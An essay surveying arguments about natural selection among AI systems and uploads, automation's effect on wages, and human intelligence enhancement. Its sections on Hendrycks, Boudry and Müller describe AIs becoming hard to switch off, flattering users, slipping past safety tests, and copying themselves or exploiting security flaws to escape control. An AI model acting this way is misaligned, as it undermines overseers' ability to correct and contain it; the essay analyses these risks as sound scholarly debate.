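People today have more leisure and comfort than their ancestors did, although competition has never stopped. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inclinations suit an older environment and no longer maximise the number of our descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but few men do. Couples in rich countries choose to have far fewer children than they could support.

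Groups that choose to have more children than others can grow very fast. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children on average. If a thousand people had families of this size and a million others had two children per couple, the descendants of the thousand would be a majority within five generations. This assumes that every child survives and keeps the custom. If even one generation preferred small families, the group would still be a minority after five generations.

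Average income has risen over the past two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Population growth is limited because people want few children and children take many years to grow up. Uploads would not face the second limit, since a copy is an adult from the start, and Bostrom thought their population might double within days. If the number of uploads doubled every week while the economy doubled every four weeks, average income would fall by seven-eighths in the first four weeks. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. Expanding into space would help only temporarily because, by Bostrom's estimate, the resources within reach would grow roughly with the square of time, while unlimited copying would increase the population exponentially.

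This is a good argument against assuming that prosperity will continue by itself. It applies only if agents can copy themselves without limit and some of them want to, so it doesn't predict that prosperity will end. A law limiting copying, or a shared preference for few copies, would prevent unlimited copying as long as nobody could deviate from it.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala compares Bostrom's scenarios to a laboratory experiment. In 1967, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to make copies. He moved some of the copies to a fresh dish and repeated the process. The strands that copied fastest took over, and after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, losing everything that didn't help it copy. Sotala expects something similar to happen to minds as technology removes the constraints that make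 human traits useful.

The comparison shows how quickly selection can remove what is no longer useful. But the RNA needed only to be copied, because Spiegelman supplied everything else, while agents in an economy would still have to plan, bargain and cooperate. Spiegelman also controlled the conditions, and could have favoured different strands by changing the rule for transferring copies.

Play and art might survive if they remained useful as costly signals. A costly signal is a display that is hard to fake because only someone with the advertised quality can produce it. A peacock's tail signals health because a sickly bird could not sustain one. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may likewise advertise a fit body or a quick mind, which would explain why people did these things long before modern comforts. Future agents might also need to advertise their qualities.

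Bostrom could not rule this out, but he doubted it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves don't need mates. Advanced agents may also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would not need to judge it by its poems. Some costly signals are also not worth keeping. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public. The point about auditors seems the strongest because it applies to any quality an inspector can measure, but it is less convincing for originality, which may be impossible to judge without seeing the work.

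### The argument that selection will favour selfish AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied evolutionary reasoning to the AI systems that companies build and sell, which, unlike uploads, already exist. He argued that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

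Natural selection operates wherever three conditions hold, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- **Variation**: individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention**: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness**: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes. AI development appears to meet all of them, since companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy the designs that succeed. Hendrycks gives web browsers as a similar case. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft based the replacement on the technology behind Chrome, a rival browser.

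The Price equation, which Hendrycks mentions, expresses the process mathematically. Let *z* be the strength of some trait in a system, *w* the number of successors the system has, and a bar an average over all systems. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next, Δz̄, is given by

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait have more successors. The last term is the average change in the trait from a system to its successors, weighted by each system's number of successors.

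Hendrycks expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one told never to break it, because the first has more options. Suppose 10% of agents are of the first, unscrupulous type, and each has 1.2 successors for every one that a law-abiding agent has. If successors all keep their parent's instruction, the unscrupulous share rises to 11.8% in one generation and becomes a majority after 13. But if developers retrain a fifth of the unscrupulous agents' successors to obey the law, the share falls to 9.4% in one generation despite the same advantage. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which type will become more common.

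Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect the unscrupulous type to win. Companies that hand more decisions to AI and remove human checks will save money and beat their rivals. An AI that a company can easily switch off is more likely to disappear than one that has become essential to its operations. Users may also keep a system that only appears useful, which rewards flattery. AI generations could be very short, leaving people little time to respond to these pressures. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system at others' expense, and does not assume that the system wants to spread. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish without any intent.

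That definition is so broad that it covers a washing machine that replaces a laundry worker, because the machine spreads at her expense. If selfishness means only this, selection will probably favour it, but that is much less alarming than concluding that selection will favour machines that deceive people and seize power.

His historical evidence has a similar gap. He argues that competition has already eroded safety, because AI developers moved from programs whose rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to more capable deep learning systems that nobody fully understands. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that each generation of AI has been more selfish than the last, which his conclusion requires.

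### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or don't let those dogs breed. The result is the opposite of selfishness, because when selectors have foresight, the outcome depends on what they want.

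Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated if people decide which ones breed, and feral if they have escaped this control. AI systems are domesticated by this standard, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. The two philosophers therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They say he uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

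They add, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Animals inherit mainly from their parents and change in small steps, whereas engineers borrow ideas from rival companies and can redesign a whole system at once. Engineers influence both terms of the Price equation, since they choose which systems to copy and deliberately change the copies.

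Competition between companies need not undermine this control. Flying has become much safer in a competitive industry, because passengers value safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say that nuclear power has also become safer, contrary to what early critics expected.

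Aviation is a favourable comparison because people who die in a plane crash are usually the airline's customers. An AI system can harm people who never bought it. Its buyers therefore have less reason to demand safety, which depends more on regulation and liability. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor, which makes its failures harder to anticipate, and that engineers cannot inspect its workings as easily. They answer that early farmers bred crops successfully without knowing anything about genes. But those farmers sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, and a comparable mistake with a very capable AI could do much more damage.

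Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that such traits would come from the selectors' aims, not from blind competition.

A clever enough AI might work out what its selectors want and hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with such a plan is already selfish, so the plan can't explain how it became selfish. That reply works if deception has to be deliberate, but Boudry himself gives the example of a moth whose wings deceive predators although the moth understands nothing. If safety tests catch only some of the systems that misbehave, developers will copy the ones that slip through, whether or not those systems are trying to hide anything. Boudry and Friederich respond that the problem would have to build up over many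 generations without developers noticing and correcting it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. Whether it could happen depends on how good the tests are.

### AIs that reproduce without human control

Boudry and Friederich concede that if superintelligent AIs escaped human control and competed for survival over many generations, selection would probably make them dominant and hard to switch off, and they would be a grave danger to human societies.

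In 2026 the debate turned to how close this situation is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry responds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* by restating the case for domestication.

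Boudry illustrates the difference with two computer programs. In Tierra, simulated organisms compete for memory and processing time without human selection, and parasites and deception have evolved within this closed environment. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite themselves. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

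Müller and his co-authors object that farmers select animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't help the animals escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people stay in control because of the gap in cognitive ability. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But this is little evidence that current AI agents will be easy to control, because a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents can write software and operate other computers.

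The critics also point out that once a developer publishes a system, anyone can copy and modify it, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that dogs and crops had thousands of breeders too, and that people with different tastes are less likely to produce one uniformly selfish type. He is right that having many breeders is not the same as blind selection. But some breeders, as he admits, may be irresponsible or malicious, and one lineage bred to spread and avoid detection could cause trouble even if all the others were harmless.

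*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but denies that current systems deceive anyone for their own benefit. He argues that they imitate the deceptive people in their training data, and that whether the deception works has no effect on their future copies. This distinction helps in deciding whether selection caused the behaviour, though it would matter less to someone an AI had misled.

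Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral at some point, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. They would be hard to eradicate, since any imperfect attempt would leave the most resistant ones to multiply, as antibiotics do with bacteria. He expects people to use obedient AIs to hunt the feral ones, in a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He thinks this would not end the world, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

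Boudry mentions an exception in a footnote: humans wiped out several species of large animals. This may be the most relevant precedent, because one side was far more intelligent than the other. He answers that feral AIs would also have to compete with domesticated ones. That is reassuring only if the domesticated AIs are about as capable as the feral ones and stay loyal.

Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They say this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but could lead to uncontrolled selection. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation show that developers can fail to contain capable systems, not that natural selection has made those systems selfish.

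Boudry supports his critics' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Enforcing the ban would require a way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems.

### Competition with obedient machines

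The domestication argument is a better reply to Hendrycks than to Bostrom. The machine-run firms in the wealth example could obey every law and every instruction from their owners and still overtake everyone else by growing faster. The Mindless Outsourcers scenario does not depend on a failure of domestication either. Each upload deliberately chooses to rent a better module, and consciousness is lost through many choices that made sense individually. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can produce outcomes nobody intended, but their argument is about whether such competition would make AIs selfish.

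Selection can act on companies and countries even if people control every AI. A company that keeps human staff for the staff's sake may lose business to one that replaces them with cheaper machines. Bostrom made a similar argument about societies. He thought that societies that supported activities that make life worthwhile, even when this reduced output, would fall behind those that did not, so he proposed a single world authority.

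How much this matters depends on how large the difference in growth is. Countries with long holidays have coexisted for decades with countries where people work much more, and they haven't had to give up those holidays to survive. If one economy grows by 3% a year and another by 2%, the first takes about 70 years to double in size relative to the second. At the growth rates in the wealth example, 10% and 2%, it takes about nine years.

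## Human labour in competition with machines

Most people live on what they earn, so a gap in growth rates matters less to them than whether anyone would still pay for their work. Many commentators expect people to stay employed even if machines did every task better, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less other output to do it than her rivals would, which is possible even if she is worse than they are at every task.

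Imagine a town with one robot and one tailor, Anna. The robot is better at both of the jobs the town needs.

| | Shirts sewn in an hour | Pages translated in an hour | Pages given up for each shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Anna and the robot each work ten hours a day. Without trade, Anna might split her day evenly and end up with 10 shirts and 5 translated pages. The robot sews for two hours and translates for eight, which gives its owner 20 shirts and 800 pages. Both Anna and the owner can be better off if they trade. If Anna sews all day and sells half of her 20 shirts to the owner for five pages each, she ends up with 10 shirts and 50 pages. The robot then needs to sew for only one hour, and its owner ends up with 20 shirts and 850 pages.

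The owner buys from Anna, who sews at a fifth of the robot's speed, because every hour the robot spends sewing means 100 fewer translated pages. He faces this trade-off only because the town has a fixed number of robots. If he could cheaply add another, one could translate while the other sewed, and he would have much less reason to pay Anna.

### The ceiling on wages

Suppose robots become plentiful and rent for $2.50 an hour. A robot needs 12 minutes to sew the two shirts that take Anna an hour, and 12 minutes cost 50 cents. A customer who doesn't care who made the shirts won't pay her more than that. In general, where buyers are indifferent to who does the work,

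wage ≤ hourly cost of a machine × machine hours needed to replace an hour of human work

The same limit applies to an accountant if 50 cents of computing can do an hour of her work.

Anna still has a comparative advantage in sewing, and trade still helps her. Her 50 cents buys 20 pages of translation, whereas she could translate only one page in an hour herself. But 50 cents won't pay her rent. Barnett (2025) likewise argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, that comparative advantage shows people gain by specialising and trading, but that their wages can still be too low to buy enough food.

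The ceiling also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of the institute's research, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a ceiling of 50 cents would fall below 4 cents within a year. Few people are paid to take such tests, so the ceiling in most occupations has probably fallen more slowly. The ceiling does not apply to work that no machine can do.

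### Hanson's economy of uploads

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out how copying uploaded minds cheaply would affect wages. He assumed that people would learn to upload brains before they could write equally intelligent software from scratch. In his example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer is indifferent to having copies of herself around, and someone offers to pay for one.

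1. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which requires some minimum income.
2. The copy can borrow the price of its computer and body and repay the loan from its wages, so she doesn't need savings.
3. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the minimum, another copy is worth making. Copying stops when their wage has fallen to about that level.

If even a few uploaded lawyers were willing to be copied, their copies would push the wage down to roughly the lowest that any one of them would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, even as the total number of lawyers rose. A large fraction of the profession could be copies of one person. In trades where no upload had experience, a lender could pay for a copy to learn the job.

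Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. Dividing the training cost among copies puts humans at a severe disadvantage. If a legal education costs $500,000 and 10,000 copies share the cost, each copy has to recover $50, while a human lawyer has to recover the full amount.

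Hanson saw some obstacles. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, a large family of identical minds might do badly at creative work, and newcomers learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues. A family of copies might also agree to limit its numbers to keep wages up, but an equally skilled rival could undercut it. His key assumption is that nobody forcibly stops the copying. He expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell. *The Age of Em*, a summary of his later book, describes humans living comfortably on the margins of the upload economy, though not on wages.

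### When automation raises wages and when it lowers them

Machines have raised wages for two centuries, so any model of falling wages has to explain what would change. Hanson's explanation, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is that machines complement workers when the machines get better at jobs they already do, and replace workers when they take over new jobs. At first the complementary effect is larger, and wages rise with computer productivity. Once computers do most jobs, replacement can dominate, and wages may fall as fast as computer prices.

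Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks that differ in complexity. People can do all of them, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task people can. The tasks are complements, so having plenty of one does not fully make up for a shortage of another.

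A stripped-down version of the model shows how wages behave. Let *m* be the share of tasks that machines can do and *k* the amount of capital per worker, where one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one person. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output per worker *y* and the wage *w* are

y = 1 / [m²/k + (1 − m)²]

w = [(1 − m) × y]²

These formulas hold until *m* reaches k/(k + 1). After that, people do some of the automated tasks too, a worker is worth the same as a unit of capital, and the wage stays at 1.

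| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 9 units of capital per worker | Wage with 99 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 10 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 19 |
| 90% | 1 | 30 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines do most of the work and labour becomes scarce. Later it lowers them, because workers crowd into the few remaining tasks. With 9 units of capital, the wage gain has disappeared by the time machines can do 90% of tasks, whereas with 99 units, wages at that point are 30 times their original level. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do every task, more capital can no longer keep wages up.

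In one set of economic scenarios, the effect of automation on wages depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. In a business-as-usual scenario without a limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages rise at about the pace of the past century. In two scenarios with a limit, machines can do every task after 20 years in one and after 5 in the other. The economy grows much faster in both, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In a final scenario, a burst of automation lowers wages, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages recover once investment has caught up.

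There is arguably a limit to the work humans can do, because the human brain has finite computing power. Anyone who expects superintelligence should expect machines to reach that limit eventually. Society could still reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing.

### Could everyone's wages rise anyway?

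In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about what workers would earn after full automation. He assumes that a finite amount of computing is enough to do any kind of work and that the supply of computing grows without bound. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as arts and crafts.

In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people might still do some of it alongside them. None of it can be left entirely to people, because their output would stay fixed while machine output grew, holding everything else back. The simplest textbook account of specialisation might suggest otherwise. Wages for bottleneck work settle at the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. Wages for supplementary work that people keep for themselves are lower still, since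 otherwise automating that work would be profitable.

Labour's share of income goes to zero, so people are outcompeted as workers in the relative sense. Restrepo illustrates the scale with estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. At the higher figure for a brain, ten billion people would perform 10^28 operations a second, about one part in 10^26 of the total.

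Yet he shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AGI. If 1% of workers were sent to a zone where nobody uses AGI, they could produce what they produced before. So if a competitive market leaves them outside the zone, they must earn at least as much outside it. Anna's 50 cents is less alarming if everything she wants to buy can be made with computing alone, because its price then falls with the price of computing.

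This guarantee only compares workers' final wages with their wages in an economy with no computing at all, the row with no automation in the table above. In that row the wage is 1 at both the start and the end, so the theorem holds. But a worker who has 9 units of capital and lives when machines do 70% of tasks earns 4.3, and would lose more than three-quarters of that by the end. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also warn that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to stop paying workers what they contribute.

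The zone argument also requires that people and computing be the only scarce resources. If machines also use the land and energy that workers in the zone need, the workers may no longer be able to afford them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources.

Barnett expects the opposite in the long run. His key assumption is that production needs something that investment can't create more of, such as land. He writes output as

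Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where *A* is technology, *L* is labour including AGI, *K* is capital and *W* is land. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land and technology stay fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c). Suppose *c* is 0.1. A thousandfold expansion then halves wages, and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter. Technology only has to double to cancel out the first of these.

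Barnett accepts that innovation might keep wages from falling for many years, but argues that it couldn't do so forever, since productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. When innovation slows, each additional machine lowers wages. In a world without machines, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people would starve and labour would become scarce again, pushing wages back up. AGI would remove this limit, since machines could keep working for less than the cost of a human's food.

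Barnett guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are personal estimates, not outputs of the model, whose conclusion about the direction of wages is more robust than its timing. He also stresses that low wages need not mean starvation. In *Life after work* (2025), written with Besiroglu and Erdil for a company in the automation business, he predicts that people would prosper on other income.

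### Scarce computing, human service and slow adoption

If computing is scarce, its owners will use it first for whatever pays best, and people can earn more doing the rest. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once. Running continuously, they would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people on a 40-hour week, compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. This comparison understates the machines' capacity if they get more done in an hour than people do, and Epoch AI adds that the same memory could run billions of copies of more efficient open models. Scarcity may therefore protect many wages for some years, but the supply of chips keeps growing.

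Some buyers do care who does the work. Thompson and colleagues point out that computing can't replace athletes, because spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as a candidate for what would stay scarce. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an untiring team of superhuman experts were available at any hour, or keep a sick child from a better doctor because it lacked the human touch. His scepticism seems right for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but it doesn't apply to football, where people pay to watch humans compete.

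Demand of this kind can keep wages high even when machines can produce everything else. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes economies in which labour is unnecessary for growth but not a perfect substitute for capital. One production function with these properties is Y = K + √(K × L). If labour (*L*) is 1 and capital (*K*) grows from 100 to 10,000, the wage rises from 5 to 50, but labour's share of income falls from 4.5% to 0.5%. It is unclear how many people could work this way. If everyone who lost an office job tried to become a musician or a waiter, competition among humans would hold down pay.

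Adoption may also be slow. Hanson argued in MIT Technology Review that computers had improved exponentially while displacing workers at a modest, fairly constant rate, because jobs differ enormously in the computing they require. He thought ordinary robots might take two to four centuries to do almost all jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, in which human labour remains cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

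If a machine costs a thousand times as much as a worker and its cost halves each year, it will cost the same as the worker in ten years. At the 13-fold annual decline that Epoch AI measured, this would take less than three years. That measurement doesn't include the cost of rebuilding a workplace around a new system, which may fall much more slowly.

### What the employment figures show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examine payroll records from the American company ADP. Their August 2026 update follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

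The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There is no comparable gap among older workers.

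The declines in employment came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. They were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it mainly to assist their own work. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

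Factors other than AI could explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the estimate barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Education is harder to rule out. Young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, but controlling for the share of workers with degrees reduces the gap to 9 points. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Alternatively, AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

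Exposed occupations had also been losing ground since mid-2020, when a pandemic boom ended, though the decline continued well after the boom had reversed. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. The payroll sample may also be unusual, since it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Their figures suggest that young people at these firms probably did suffer a setback, but AI's part in it remains uncertain.

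Even a perfect measurement of AI's effect so far would be weak evidence about a world of superintelligence. In Hanson's account and in the table above, wages rise for a long time before they fall, so optimists and pessimists should both expect healthy employment today. A fall in wages would not prove the pessimists right either, because in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios wages collapse and later recover.

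Workers today can also move to jobs that machines can't do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, relies on such moves. In its extreme scenario, the American economy is 32% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower. Workers shift to other occupations, where wages grow faster. If machines could do those jobs too, displaced workers could move only to work where customers insist on a human.

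## Keeping pace through enhancement and merging

A transhumanist would argue that displaced workers need not compete with the brains they were born with. Enhancement would improve their ability to think, whereas retraining only changes what they know. The main proposals are to improve the brain biologically, connect it to computers, or replace it with an upload. Any of these would help people keep pace only if it arrived before machines had pulled far ahead and could keep improving as fast as the machines did.

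### Biological enhancement

According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected only modest gains from measures such as better nutrition and saw more potential in genetics. The simplest genetic method is embryo selection. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A laboratory takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA, and adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. The couple then implant the embryo with the highest score.

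Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is

gain = s × m

Here *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and *m* is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo is likely to exceed the average. Shulman and Bostrom set *s* at 7.5 points. The value of *m* rises slowly, from 0.56 with two embryos to 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the head of a gene-editing startup, gives lower figures, which imply that *s* is about 4 points.

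| Embryos to choose from | IQ gain, Shulman and Bostrom | IQ gain, *How to Make Superbabies* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | not given |

A gain of 11.5 points is roughly the difference between a clerical and a professional job, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper. Couples today would gain much less. The independent researcher Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic scores of 2016 would add about 3 points. IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and some of those fail to implant or are miscarried. He estimated the feasible gain at 0.4 to 0.7 points, using records from two groups of patients.

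Even 6 points is less than the 8 points that typically separate one person's scores on two tests a month apart, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out. Polygenic scores also predict differences between family members less well than differences between strangers, according to *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a medical study from September 2026. This is a serious weakness because couples are choosing between sibling embryos.

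Larger gains would require many generations of selection. Shulman and Bostrom describe a way to fit these into a few years, called iterated embryo selection:

1. Test a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up.

They estimate that five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add less than 65 IQ points, and ten rounds less than 130. Ten rounds would take about five years, but nobody can yet carry out the second step reliably with human cells. Gwern thinks the method is more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. A gain of 130 points also extrapolates far beyond any person who has ever lived, so nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

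Children then have to grow up, so an embryo implanted in late 2026 would become a 25-year-old researcher in about 2052. AI systems took fifteen months to master CORE-Bench, about as long as an embryo takes to become a six-month-old baby. A reader in the discussion under *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument with people in place of machines. The logic is the same, but each round of human improvement takes a couple of decades. Biology therefore looks hopeless as a way to win a race that is already under way.

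### Cleverer people instead of cleverer machines

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wants to amplify human intelligence for a different reason, to produce a generation of people smart enough to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity. He spent seven years on that problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve it.

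*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of having many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above average. That would be an IQ of 205, a level expected in about one person in a trillion, and only around a hundred billion people have ever lived. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, choosing among a thousand embryos would add less than a quarter of the required 105 points. The plan therefore depends on iterated selection, extensive gene editing or something equally undeveloped.

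In a post titled *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the common objection that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to help, perhaps within a decade or two. He still wants researchers to pursue enhancement aggressively. This is reasonable if there is a fair chance that AGI won't arrive until the second half of the century, either because it proves harder than expected or because governments hold it back, but if it arrives in the 2030s, the enhanced children will still be at school.

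It is also unclear whether smarter people would make AI safer. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) noted that a smarter humanity might be wiser, but might also build dangerous AI sooner. Work on making AI more capable is easier to divide among many researchers than work on making it friendly, so a larger supply of talent could speed up capability work more. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), published under the name tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen expects amplifying human intelligence to reduce the danger, but he asks for counterarguments and acknowledges that he might talk himself out of the project.

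*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes Beren Millidge's argument that greatly enhanced humans would pose a deeper alignment problem than AI, unless we assume that they would share our values because they are human. This assumption has some support, since enhanced children would grow up in human families and inherit human emotions. But clever people with ordinary emotions have done terrible things, and we have no experience with people who have an IQ of 205.

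### Links between brains and computers

Brain implants could enhance adults without waiting for a new generation. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud. He expects this to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. In his view, people don't need to fear superior machines because they will have merged with them.

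Musk's argument is about bandwidth, or how fast information can pass between a person and a computer. He told a conference in Dubai in 2017 that a computer can communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. He argued that a faster link would let people form a "symbiosis" with AI instead of falling behind it. Altman wrote in the same year that such a merger might happen between 2025 and 2075, and he considered it the best-case scenario for humanity's survival, according to Inc. Russia. He also thought the merger had begun with phones and social media.

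Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build the link. Vance's *The Merge* describes how the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The electrodes detect the activity of nearby neurons. When Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, thinks about moving a cursor, software translates this activity into a command that moves it.

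The measured rates are impressive for a medical device. An able-bodied person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), a French summary of the company's publications. Several Neuralink patients have reached that range, and one exceeded it in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving their fingers. These are the company's own figures, but academic researchers have reported comparable results. In 2023, Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, though with a large vocabulary the software got about a quarter of the words wrong.

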